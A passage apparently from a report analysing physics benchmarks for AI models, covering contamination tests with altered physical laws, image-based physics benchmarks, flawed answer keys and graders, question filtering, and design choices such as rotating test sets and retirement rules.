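| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

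Only 6 of the 15 trials passed every check, but the predictions were right in 14. GPT-5.5 failed three trials only because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly structured. Gemini's failures are more relevant to memorisation, because in four of its five trials it reintroduced the real law, F = ma, even though the descriptions contradicted it.

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, which appears in training data mainly as a theory that turned out to be wrong. The models again passed 6 of 15 trials. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second, and the models passed no trials. They almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount, because they reverted to real physical relations.

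This is good evidence that familiar laws can interfere with a model's reasoning, but the rule in Decay World may have contributed to the failures because, taken literally, it's hard to apply consistently. If an orbit's radius and the speed along it both shrink by 1%, the time for one orbit stays the same, yet an observer can also measure that time directly. The right answer then depends on which quantities the rule covers.

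The sample is too small for precise pass rates or a ranking. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 of 15 runs from 20% to 64%, and for 0 of 15 it runs from 0% to 20%. Claude's three passes against Gemini's one in the F = mv world could easily be chance (p = 0.52 by Fisher's exact test). The 45 trials also cover only three worlds. None of them follows ordinary physics, so there is no control to show how much of the failure rate comes from the strange laws and how much from the strict procedure.

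### What a drop can mean

Memorised answers are only one reason a model might do worse on an altered question. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is easier to work with than one with sides 3.1, 4.3 and 5.3, especially for a model without a calculator.

The new answer key may also be wrong. Suppose a block starts at rest on a 30° slope with a friction coefficient μ of 0.3. Its acceleration is

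a = g(sin 30° − μ cos 30°) ≈ 2.4 m/s²

If a program changes μ to 0.7 and reuses the formula, the new reference answer is −1.0 m/s², which means the block accelerates uphill. But friction would hold the block in place, so the correct acceleration is zero. Grading against this reference answer penalises correct reasoning and rewards mechanical use of the formula. If someone corrects the reference answer, the question becomes a useful test of whether a model checks the conditions under which a formula holds.

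A tester can separate these causes by having models use a calculator on both versions, checking each new answer independently, and scoring both versions the same way. Any remaining drop is better evidence of memorisation.

A score that does not drop is also hard to interpret. A model that has learned that the tension in the rope problem is P/(3√6) can give the right answer for any weight P. Changing the weight would therefore detect a model that had memorised only a number, but not one that had learned the formula by training on the solved problem or on dozens of close variants. Such training is still contamination by the usual definition, although it teaches the model something more useful than a single answer.

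Changing a question's conditions is a stronger test because the model has to derive a new formula. But if developers train on many combinations of conditions, even the altered question may be familiar. At some point, the distinction between memorising problems and learning physics becomes a matter of degree, since students also learn by solving many similar exercises.

### How much of the rise contamination can explain

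Memorised answers probably explain only a small part of the rise in physics scores. In the comparison of olympiads, the best estimate of Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage on older exams is three points, though the data are also compatible with an advantage of about ten. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose by more than 57 points in three years. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the tests are different and GPQA's multiple-choice answers may be easier to memorise.

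Results on new questions are stronger evidence that most of the improvement is real. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold-medal level on an olympiad exam held after its release. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, whose answers were unpublished when it was tested. Celia's result on the 2026 IPhO also supports this, though the account of it is promotional. None of these results rules out extensive training on similar problems, which may well explain much of the rise.

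Contamination matters more for the ranking of the leading models than for the overall trend. In September 2026, three questions separated first place from fifth on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard. The fifth-placed model could have matched the leader's score by memorising the answers to three questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

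## Physics questions with images

The evidence that models have nearly mastered closed-ended physics comes mainly from questions written in words and formulas. The 2026 expert audit dropped questions that depend on images, and the survey of 60 benchmarks left out tests with images, so neither measures how close image questions are to saturation.

### What a diagram can add

A question might ask for the current from a 12-volt battery that feeds three resistors of 2, 3 and 6 ohms, "connected as shown". The solver needs the diagram because three resistors can form eight circuits, with currents from 1.1 amperes (all three in series) to 12 amperes (all three in parallel). In the diagram, the 2-ohm resistor is in series with a parallel pair, the 3-ohm and 6-ohm resistors. The pair has a resistance of 3 × 6/(3 + 6) = 2 ohms, so the total is 4 ohms and the current is 3 amperes. The solver also has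 to match each value to the right resistor, because swapping the 2 and the 3 gives 2.7 amperes.

Other diagrams only repeat information given in the text. For example, a block that starts from rest and slides 5 metres down a frictionless 30° slope drops 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 metres and reaches √(2 × 9.8 × 2.5) = 7 metres per second. A drawing may help a student picture the situation, but it isn't needed for the calculation.

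*SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls questions like the circuit "vision-essential" and questions like the slope "vision-optional". The HiPhO olympiad benchmark, by Yu and colleagues, divides questions more finely, into those with no figure, those whose figure illustrates the text, those whose figure defines variables and those whose figure contains data. Yu and colleagues report that models score much lower when the figure defines variables or contains data, partly because they misread coordinates on plots.

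### The main benchmarks and their scores

Most image benchmarks reuse problems from textbooks, exams and contests. *OlympiadBench* (2024) is one of the older ones. PhysReason has 1,200 problems, 972 of them with images, and according to *PhysicsArena* (2025), PhysReason also assesses the individual steps of a solution. *PhyX* (Shen, Wu et al., 2025) uses realistic scenes rather than schematic sketches, and *PhysUniBench* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) collects undergraduate problems.

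Several tests from 2026 isolate particular skills. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents each problem in four forms, from pure text to a single image. *PhysAlign* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can match labels to objects. *FeynmanBench* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) uses Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to represent particle interactions. *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the largest new set, has 15,246 questions and 19,850 images, and also tests models on producing diagrams.

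| Benchmark | Level | Size | Role of the image | Early top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench, physics part | Competition | 2,334 questions | 1,958 images | 10.7% (GPT-4V) |
| PhyX | University | 3,000 questions | A realistic scene for each question | 45.8% (o4-mini) |
| SeePhys | Middle school to PhD exams | 2,000 questions | Essential in 75% | 54.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| PhysUniBench | Undergraduate | 3,304 questions | One diagram per question | About 37% |
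| SeePhys Pro | School to PhD exams | 1,000 problems in four forms | Carries more of the problem in each form | 66.5% with everything in the image (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| PhysAlign | Middle school to university | 986 problems | Labels that belong to particular objects | 71.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FeynmanBench | Particle physics | Over 2,000 tasks | The diagram is the subject | 13–17% on reconstructing how a diagram connects |

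The OlympiadBench score is the one Wang and colleagues cite, and the PhysUniBench score is from the website FirstPrinciples.

Recent scores from leading models are scarce. The latest figure in the SeePhys project's repository is 63.2%, for GPT-5 in August 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached 59.7% on PhysUniBench's open-ended questions, eight points ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 63.6% to GPT-5.2's 55.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not a leading model, scored 37.5% on 1,024 of the questions in a result from November 2026. The OlympiadBench and PhyX scores in the table come from models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so they don't show how much room for improvement is left on those tests. How much is left on PhysReason is just as unclear.

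PhysAlign's problems have the most current results and the highest scores. Working directly from text and image, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 69.9%. These scores span about one standard error, so they do not establish a ranking. *PhysScope* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) then gave two of the models additional software that keeps track of which object, moment and conditions each quantity belongs to. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88.0% and DeepSeek to 90.9%. If the accepted answers are right, the models had stalled at around 70% while still well short of the maximum possible score, and the software closed much of that gap.

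FeynmanBench looks far from saturated. The 19 models that Wang and Xiao tested identified 70–95% of the individual lines and vertices but almost never derived the full algebraic expression. However, an automated pipeline wrote the reference answers, and the experience with PHYBench's grader is a reason to check a few rejected derivations by hand before attributing the near-zero score to the models.

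### Answering without the image

A simple way to find out how much a test depends on vision is to take the images away. For SeePhys, Xiang and colleagues compared four conditions: the normal question, a written caption in place of the image, the text alone, and a single picture that contains both the text and the diagram. These are the results in per cent for the two best models:

| Model and questions | Text and image | Text and caption | Text only | All in one picture |
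|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, essential | 46.5 | 40.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
| o4-mini, optional | 68.4 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, essential | 49.0 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, optional | 72.4 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 39.6 |

The images clearly mattered on the questions labeled essential and made little difference on those labeled optional. Weighting the two groups by size, o4-mini would score 39% on the whole benchmark without images, compared with 52% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 41% instead of 55%. Both models kept about three quarters of their score, so in 2025 SeePhys mostly measured reasoning from text.

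Surprisingly, a model that couldn't see the diagrams could still answer 30% of the questions where they were labelled essential. Some diagrams show the standard arrangement, which a model can guess. Models may also have seen some of the textbook problems in training, although the SeePhys team tried to remove questions whose answers were easy to find online. The experts may also have labelled some diagrams as essential when the text was enough.

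OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32.9% on the essential questions in SeePhys with images and 16.3% without them, but this result needs checking. Shen and colleagues treat o3-mini as a text-only model and gave it captions. If it could not take images, its score doubled for some reason other than vision.

A model given captions can even outscore models given the images. On PhyX, the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.2% with captions written by GPT-4o, while the best model that saw the images scored 45.8%. Wang and colleagues found that captions also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on PhysUniBench, and concluded that models struggle to extract physics from pictures. On SeePhys, however, captions lowered the same model's scores by eight or nine points. The two studies used different questions and caption writers, and a caption can leave out a crucial value or solve part of the problem. For example,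 the caption "A 2-ohm resistor in series with a parallel pair" completes the hardest step of the circuit question.

PhyX also has versions with less text. o4-mini's score fell from 49.0% to 45.8% when Shen and colleagues removed only the wording that repeated the image, and to 24.1% when they kept just the final question. The larger drop is hard to attribute to weak vision, because the deleted text may have contained facts that the image doesn't show.

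The PhyX scores also depend heavily on the answer format. On the version without repeated text, o4-mini scored 86.9% on multiple-choice questions but 45.8% on the open-ended form of the same questions. Guessing explains only part of the gap, because a model that knew 45.8% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 59%. The options must also help it to recognise an answer or correct a mistake. The human baseline came from 15 physics students working in three groups, which scored between 75.6% and 78.9% on open-ended questions. Comparing their scores with o4-mini's multiple-choice score would wrongly suggest that the model had overtaken them.

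### Moving the problem into the image

SeePhys Pro presents a problem in four versions, keeping the physics and the answer the same while moving more of the information from the text into the image. For a circuit problem, the first version would describe everything in words. The second would show the connections in a drawing but keep the resistances in the text. The third would add the resistances to the drawing, and the fourth would put the whole question into the image, in handwriting.

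| Accuracy (%) | Text only | Structure in image | Labels in image | Everything in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| High-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 |

On the text-only version, Claude's three-point lead over Gemini is less than one standard error, because both models attempted only 200 problems. When the entire problem is in the image, Claude trails by 20 points, or about four standard errors. The image version therefore shows a clear difference between the models that the text-only version does not. Both models date from spring 2026, and it is unknown whether their successors differ as much.

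Across 15 models, the average score fell 3.0 points when the structure was moved into the image, another 7.4 when the labels were added, and another 2.9 at the final step. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reading the right quantities and attaching them to the right objects. Illegible drawings probably don't explain the drop, since the 100 students did slightly better with the diagrams than without them.

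The averages don't show changes on individual problems. GPT-5.4 solved only 65% of the problems it solved in the text-only version when everything was in the image, compared with 78% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. Some of this loss is probably ordinary variation between attempts, especially for GPT-5.4, which ran at a high temperature. Running the text-only version twice would show how much.

### Reading a diagram and using it

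A model can read a label correctly but link it to the wrong object. In one PhysAlign problem, a hinge and a cable hold up a rod, and the letter T marks the tension in the cable. A model asked what T belongs to may read the letter correctly but choose the rod. Among the ten models that Liang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of this error, at 13.8% of the labels it read correctly.

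These questions don't always require the image either. Without images, Astra's overall accuracy at linking quantities to objects fell only from 81.9% to 75.6%, partly because some of the quantities are in the text. A rule that picks the region nearest the label was right on 76.8% of the questions it applied to.

Correct links and correct answers also don't always go together. Astra got 14.5% of the links wrong on problems it solved, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got 92.1% of the links right on problems it failed.

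A model can also make mistakes after reading the picture correctly. Liu and colleagues describe a problem in which a rope makes an angle of 30° at one moment and 53° at a later one. The model represented the later scene correctly but put the earlier angle into its equation. Switching off the part of PhysScope that tracks when each quantity applies lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's solving score on 512 problems from 41.2% to 24.3%, while its accuracy at reading the images stayed at 93.8%. DeepSeek also got most of its improvement from written records, before the software added any drawings, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol improved mainly when it received the drawings too.

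Training experiments give another reason not to equate a higher score with better vision. Xiang, Zhang and their SeePhys Pro colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on about 8,000 physics problems that they had selected because they require an image. In one run, they replaced every training image with a black rectangle. They then tested the model with normal images:

| Accuracy on SeePhys Pro (%) | Before training | Trained with images | Trained with black images |
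|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 9.9 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| Everything in image | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

The model improved at least as much when it trained without seeing any images. The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers also deleted the training text, so the model probably learned from the wording of the questions and from general physics practice. The gap between the text-only and image versions grew in both runs, from 3.5 points to between 7 and 8. A larger model might learn more from the images, but the experiment shows that scores on an image benchmark can double without any visual training.

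### How PhysUniBench filtered its questions

PhysUniBench's developers had one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, attempt every candidate question 16 times, with GPT-4o as the grader. They then sorted the questions by the result:

- If all 16 answers were correct, they removed the question.
- If some were correct, they kept it as an open-ended question. There are 2,057 of these.
- If none were correct, they turned it into a multiple-choice question, using three of the model's rejected answers as the wrong options. There are 1,247 of these.

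This filter rarely removes a question unless the model almost always solves it. A question the model solves 95% of the time has a 44% chance of removal (0.95¹⁶), and one it solves 80% of the time has a 3% chance.

Removing easy questions lowers scores without making any question harder. Suppose a model always solves 400 of 1,000 candidate questions, solves another 400 half the time and never solves the other 200. It averages 60% on the full set and 33% after the 400 easy questions are removed. FirstPrinciples notes that PhysUniBench's low scores partly reflect this kind of selection.

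The filter also does not ensure that the questions are hard for later models, since it guarantees only that Qwen2.5-VL-72B sometimes failed. That model scores 32.8% on the open-ended questions, and GPT-5.2 scores 59.7%. A future model could solve nearly all of them.

The questions that the model failed all 16 times carry a further risk, because it may have failed them due to a wrong reference solution. In that case, one of its rejected answers may be correct and may now be listed as an incorrect option. A better solver would then be more likely than a guesser to lose the point.

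Some of the multiple-choice results are strange enough to justify a check. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although it scored 42.7% on the open-ended questions. GPT-5 scored 72.6% on the questions in Chinese and 44.0% on those in English. Neither result proves that the answer key is wrong, because the grading program may have misread Gemini's choices and the English questions may be harder. Wang and colleagues say that humans verified the problems.

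### Checks of answer keys, graders and images

The choice of grader can shift scores on image questions as much as on text questions. When two language models graded the same GPT-5.2 answers to PhysUniBench, GPT-4o marked 58.0% correct and Qwen2.5-VL-72B marked 65.5% correct. Wang and colleagues are reassured that both graders gave lower scores on the harder levels, but a 7.5-point difference would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

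*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better agreement on PhyX, where two graders gave the same verdict on 98.5% of 57,072 responses. But the models were weak, and each grader accepted only about 8% of the responses, so the graders must have disagreed on roughly 18% of the responses that at least one of them accepted. Agreement on obviously wrong answers is weak evidence of how the graders would treat a strong model's answers.

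Some low scores on PhysAlign are also more plausibly caused by lost or unreadable answers than by an inability to do physics. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 21.3% on PhysAlign's problems, almost 50 points below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, yet it solved more of TheoPhysEval than DeepSeek did and was the best of PhysAlign's ten models at linking labels to objects. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.2% on PhysAlign but between 19% and 37% on the four versions of SeePhys Pro.

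Checks of the reference solutions are rarer. Liang and colleagues re-examined 2,400 of PhysAlign's 3,341 questions about labels and found that 97% needed no correction. This is good evidence about the labels, but the check did not cover the answers to the underlying physics problems, which PhysAlign took from six older datasets. One of these is OlympiadBench, whose physics problems PHYBench had criticised. SeePhys and PhyX, like PHYBench, had people review their questions during construction, but no outside audit of rejected answers on image questions appears to have been published.

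The images need checking too, because a text-only audit would miss a defect like the faulty graph in the 2025 International Physics Olympiad.

The high scores with PhysScope roughly limit how common such defects can be in PhysAlign. If they were as common there as in the audited text benchmarks that adapt existing exercises, a perfect solver that never matched a faulty answer would score between 74% and 87%. DeepSeek reached 90.9%, so defects are probably less common in PhysAlign than in those benchmarks, unless partial credit or lenient grading raised its score.

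## Design choices that keep a test informative

Most remedies for saturation create other problems. Harder questions tend to contain more errors, and keeping questions secret excludes physicists who could find those errors. The best design depends on which of these problems would harm the benchmark least.

### Hard questions and typical ones

The quickest way to make a benchmark harder is to try candidate questions on current models and keep the ones they fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a strict version of this filter for a test of factual knowledge, keeping a question only if five models all get it wrong. New models then start with low scores and have room to improve.

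But the filter also keeps questions that models fail only because the reference solution is wrong, and this problem grows as models improve. Suppose physicists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong reference solution that no model matches. The table shows what remains after screening with increasingly strong models.

| Sound questions the screening model solves | Sound questions kept | Defective questions kept | Defective share | Perfect solver's score |
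|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 79% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% | 49% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% | 28% |

The number of defective questions stays the same while the number of sound ones falls. In the last row, the benchmark would look extremely difficult, although most of its questions are defective.

In their Yale-led audit, Ansari and colleagues found defects in 143 of the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, or 57%. Those 143 were 28% of the 502 questions the model attempted, and the overall share of defective questions could be higher because nobody reviewed the ones it passed. A "hard" benchmark built from the model's failures would therefore consist mostly of mistakes by question writers and graders.

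Keeping only the questions that a screening model fails also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those failures are the same. On a benchmark made of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 40%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* avoids the most direct form of this bias by screening with models that are not in its ranking.

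Selecting questions that models fail is safer when a failure only triggers a review. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, tried 2,200 candidate questions on four models, then checked by hand the 1,013 that at least half of the models had failed, including 147 that all four had failed. Another warning sign is a weak model doing better than a strong one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in training questions where this happens, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong.

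The alternative is to sample problems that represent real work, whether or not models can already solve them. TheoPhysEval came closer to this because its organisers kept problems that agents could solve. A high score on such a test means that the model can do most work of that kind. However, most of the questions are easy for strong models, so a test of practical length distinguishes poorly between them. The sample can also be unrepresentative, since contributors tend to choose calculations that end in one checkable number.

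A tester can combine the two approaches by recording what the filter removed. Of 1,000 representative problems, earlier models might reliably solve 900. The tester sets those aside, spot-checks a few of them, and runs new models on the other 100. A model that solves 60 of the 100 would score about 96% on the full set. The tester can rank models by their scores on the 100 hard problems and use the full-set score to estimate how much of the work each model can do. Expert reviewers can also concentrate on the 100, which will include most of the defective problems.

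### Hidden answers, hidden questions and rotating sets

Keeping the answers secret stops a developer from training directly on them, but it also makes errors much harder to find. Checking a published solution is usually far quicker than deriving one. In the problem about four stars, the minus sign alone revealed the error. CritPt's auditors had no published solutions to check, and they could not cover 14 of the 70 challenges because they lacked the specialists.

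If a benchmark keeps its questions secret as well as its answers, as TPBench does for most of its problems, developers cannot pay physicists to write solutions for training. But outsiders then cannot check whether the wording is ambiguous.

A third option is to use each set of questions once and then publish it. Each round of First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, uses ten research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions against leaks before the test. Contributors could discuss a problem with an AI system only if the provider stored none of the conversation, and they agreed not to work for AI companies for several months. Afterwards the organisers released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

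| Design | What a developer can still train on | Who can find faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | The questions, with newly written solutions | Outsiders willing to solve each problem |
| Hidden questions and answers | Anything that leaks during testing | The organisers and people they trust |
| Rotating sets | All earlier rounds | Anyone, once a round is over |

Replacing the problems each round makes it hard to compare one round with the next. First Proof's limit on the length of the human proof rose from 5 pages in February 2026 to 8 in June and 12 in October. The scoring also changed between the second and third rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining their results into one success rate. ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team, solved two more problems in October than in June, but it also used newer models in October. Running the June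 version on the October problems would separate the effect of a better system from that of easier problems, but it would require more refereeing.

None of these arrangements prevents saturation when models get better, and Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from private test sets. A reasonable compromise for physics is to keep questions private while they are in use, let a few outside physicists check the full answer key in confidence, and publish each question once it is no longer used.

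### Getting more information from each test

More questions help, but how long a test stays useful depends on the spread of their difficulty. The table gives the standard error of a model's estimated ability on two hypothetical 100-question tests, using the ability scale from item response theory and a discrimination of 1.

| Test | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions of difficulty 0 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
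| 25 questions each of difficulty −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The first test is more precise than the second for today's model but much less precise for a better one. The second test's weakness is that somebody has to write the hardest questions, and their difficulty is a guess if no model can solve them yet.

Checkpoints like CritPt's distinguish a model that completes four of a problem's five steps from one that fails at the start, even though both get the final answer wrong. But every checkpoint needs checking, and listing them can reveal how to solve the problem. Results on steps in the same derivation also tend to be correlated, so CritPt's roughly 190 checkpoints give less information than 190 separate questions.

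Repeated attempts can separate models with the same average score. If one model has a 98% chance of solving each question and another always solves the same 98% of them, both average 98%. When credit requires five correct answers out of five, the first scores 90% (0.98⁵) and the second still scores 98%. The difference matters to a user who can't check the answers, but measuring it makes the test five times as expensive to run.

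Cost can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. On TheoPhysEval, where the two leading agents' scores were too close to rank, Opus's run cost about twice as much as Astra's. First Proof (2026) reported a much larger difference in its October round:

| System | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 | $5 |
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | $210 |

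On a ten-problem test, scores of 9 and 7 are no evidence that one system is better (p = 0.58 by Fisher's exact test), but a fiftyfold difference in cost is clear even with so few problems. If ProofCouncil's two extra successes reflect a real advantage, each cost more than $900.

Cost per solved problem is misleading when accuracies differ, because a system that solves only the easy problems looks cheap. Prices also depend on companies' commercial decisions. Computing time and token counts are useful additions, although they are hard to compare between models of different sizes.

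### Checking, correcting and retiring a benchmark

Several kinds of maintenance would have prevented or exposed the faults in the audited physics benchmarks:

| Practice | What it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert solves each problem before release | Wrong reference solutions and missing assumptions | Hours or days per problem | Both experts make the same mistake |
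| Developers test the grader on equivalent answers | Rejected correct answers | Little, once the variants exist | Models use notation that the variants lack |
| Leaderboards publish error bars | Rankings based on luck | Repeated runs | Error bars leave out biased grading |
| Corrections get version numbers | Confusion between old and new scores | Regrading or rerunning old models | Older models are no longer available |
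| Each score has a contamination status | High scores from leaked questions | Record-keeping | Developers don't disclose their training data |
| The designers set a retirement rule in advance | Rankings from a saturated test | A replacement | Organisers keep a popular test anyway |

Language models can reduce the work of the first check. The Beam report had a model answer each question several times and collected the alternative answers that kept recurring. A model then compared each alternative with the reference answer. If both satisfied the question's conditions, the question was underspecified, and if neither did, it was contradictory.

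The Beam team dropped the questions that failed these checks, which is reasonable for training data, but automatic removal would be risky on a benchmark. If several models share a misconception, their common wrong answer would look like evidence that the question is flawed, and the filter would delete a question that exposes a weakness. An expert should decide whether to remove such questions.

A test of a grader needs enough examples to detect even a low rate of rejecting correct answers. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers still has a 5% chance of accepting 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). Accepting all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, at least for answers of that kind. The examples should include correct answers from every major developer's models, because a grader that wrongly rejects some models' answers more often than others' can reverse a ranking.

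Benchmarks are easier to correct if testers keep the models' full responses. If the grader or answer key is wrong, testers can regrade those responses without running the models again, though they need new responses if the wording of a question changes. Either way, testers should report the version number next to the score. In autumn 2026, "CritPt" could mean the original benchmark, with a top score of 36%, or a corrected version on which a leading model scored about 88%.

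A short contamination status could list the dates when the questions and solutions became public and whether each model was released before or after them.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators set the criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. A good rule for physics might have two conditions: the best models from different developers score too close together to separate, and an expert review attributes most of their remaining failures to the benchmark. The second condition can trigger retirement or repair at any score. It would have applied to HLE-Physics at 47%, while a rule requiring a score of 95% would have kept the test in use indefinitely. Developers can still use a retired benchmark to quickly check that a new model isn't worse than its predecessor at basic physics.

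### Research tasks from published papers

Some newer benchmarks move away from short questions with one final answer. *PRL-Bench* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) turns 100 theoretical and computational papers, published in *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026, into longer tasks. Each task states a research goal and leaves the choice of method to the model. Most tasks have several fairly independent parts, so that one early mistake does not invalidate the rest of the work.

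The models could run code but not search the web, where they might have found the original paper. GPT-5 awarded points for both final answers and intermediate steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score over five runs, 44.3 out of 100, and the other five models averaged between 33.9 and 40.1. These results date from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced all six.

A top score of 44 suggests plenty of room for improvement, but only if the tasks are sound, and the one that Zhang and colleagues print in full gives some reason for doubt. It concerns a lattice gauge theory, a model of forces on a grid of points. The task gives the total energy as

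H = H_M + H_B + H_E

without a formula for any of the three terms. It then asks for numerical results that depend on how the coupling constants enter those terms. A solver has to guess the conventions, as in the CritPt question about the Kitaev honeycomb model. By the standard that Ansari and colleagues used, a reviewer could well call this a benchmark error.

The task assigns 5 points to the last part, but the marking scheme lists 8. Three of those are for the total energy at three different times, which is the same each time because energy is conserved, and a fourth is for recognising that it is conserved. Half of the listed points therefore depend on one result.

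One example can't show how common such faults are. The benchmark's own error analysis can't either, because the judge has to treat the reference answers as correct. It assigns every wrong answer to one of four types (conceptual, derivation, calculation or incomplete), none of which covers a faulty question. For most models, it classes about half of the failures as conceptual errors, but an unknown share of these may result from defective tasks. Zhang and colleagues had experts cross-check the tasks but acknowledge that imperfections may remain. An audit of rejected answers would show whether the 44 mainly reflects stagnation or a hidden ceiling caused by faulty tasks.

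The tasks are also more structured than real research. Zhang and colleagues note that the tasks provide more background than a researcher would have and never require models to test a hypothesis and abandon it.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that focuses on this process of testing and abandoning ideas. It contains 22 simulated worlds in which particles follow unusual laws. For example, gravity may fade quickly with distance, invisible particles may pull on the visible ones, or a force may periodically reverse direction.

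An agent investigates a world in rounds. In each round it places test particles, chooses their starting velocities and charges, and receives noisy measurements of how they move. At the end it submits a written explanation of the law and a Python function that predicts the motion. The agent passes only if the function's average squared error on new particles is less than 10% of the variance in their motion and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 from a language model using an expert-written marking scheme.

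The second condition matters because a wrong law can predict well. Take a screened force that weakens with distance r as e^(−r/5)/r². An agent that experiments only between r = 1 and r = 2 could fit the data to within 2% with the simpler formula 0.82/r^2.29. At r = 10, that formula gives about three times the true force because it leaves out the screening.

These are the results for the two best of the 11 models:

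| Model | Passed per attempt | Passed at least once in five | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 8, while no other model passed more than two. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately, and on the worlds that each could pass, it succeeded in about 60% of attempts, against 53% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three-world difference is less than one standard error, so the test separates these two models from the rest but can't rank them against each other.

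The ranking also depended on how many rounds of experiments the agents could run. GPT-5.5 gave the better explanations with 2, 4 or 8 rounds, and Claude did with 16. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its parameters, while Claude keeps revising the law itself. Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the positions were random. They struggled most with worlds that contain something hidden, such as an extra dimension or several kinds of particle.

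This design avoids several faults in older benchmarks. The simulator generates the correct motion, so nobody can make an arithmetic mistake in the answer key. No textbook contains the laws of these worlds. Eleven of the worlds are public and eleven are private, so if a later model improved only on the public ones, it probably trained on them.

The weak point is the grading of explanations. The only judge was Claude Opus 4.6, from the same family as the leading model. Wiemann and colleagues point out that this judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations at three of the four round limits, which makes simple favouritism unlikely but does not exclude a smaller bias. The pass marks are also somewhat arbitrary. Some worlds might be impossible to identify from noisy data in the rounds allowed, in which case the highest achievable score is below 100%. Giving the same worlds to physicists would help to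 determine whether this is the case.

The scores probably understate what the best models can do now, because they are from May 2026 and the models ran at their default reasoning settings. Wiemann and colleagues also caution that training on such worlds could raise scores without making models better at scientific discovery in general.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give agents no research task, not even an instruction to look for a law. The agents explore worlds with altered physics and have to notice for themselves that, for instance, heavier objects fall more slowly. They left some anomalies uninvestigated and only partly identified the laws. Language models create the scenes and grade the reports without human help, so the test is easy to extend, but no expert is there to catch mistakes the models share.

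### Proofs graded by referees

Mathematicians have gone further in replacing automatic grading. In First Proof's second round, in June 2026, experts graded 39 complete proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Revisions counted as minor if a competent mathematician could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

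Grading the whole argument removes the reward for guessing. One problem was to determine whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. The correct answer is yes, and a random guess would have a 50% chance of full marks if only the final answer were graded. Referees also found faults that grading only the answer would miss. Proofs often covered routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to a geometry problem followed a published proof closely, down to its labels, without crediting it.

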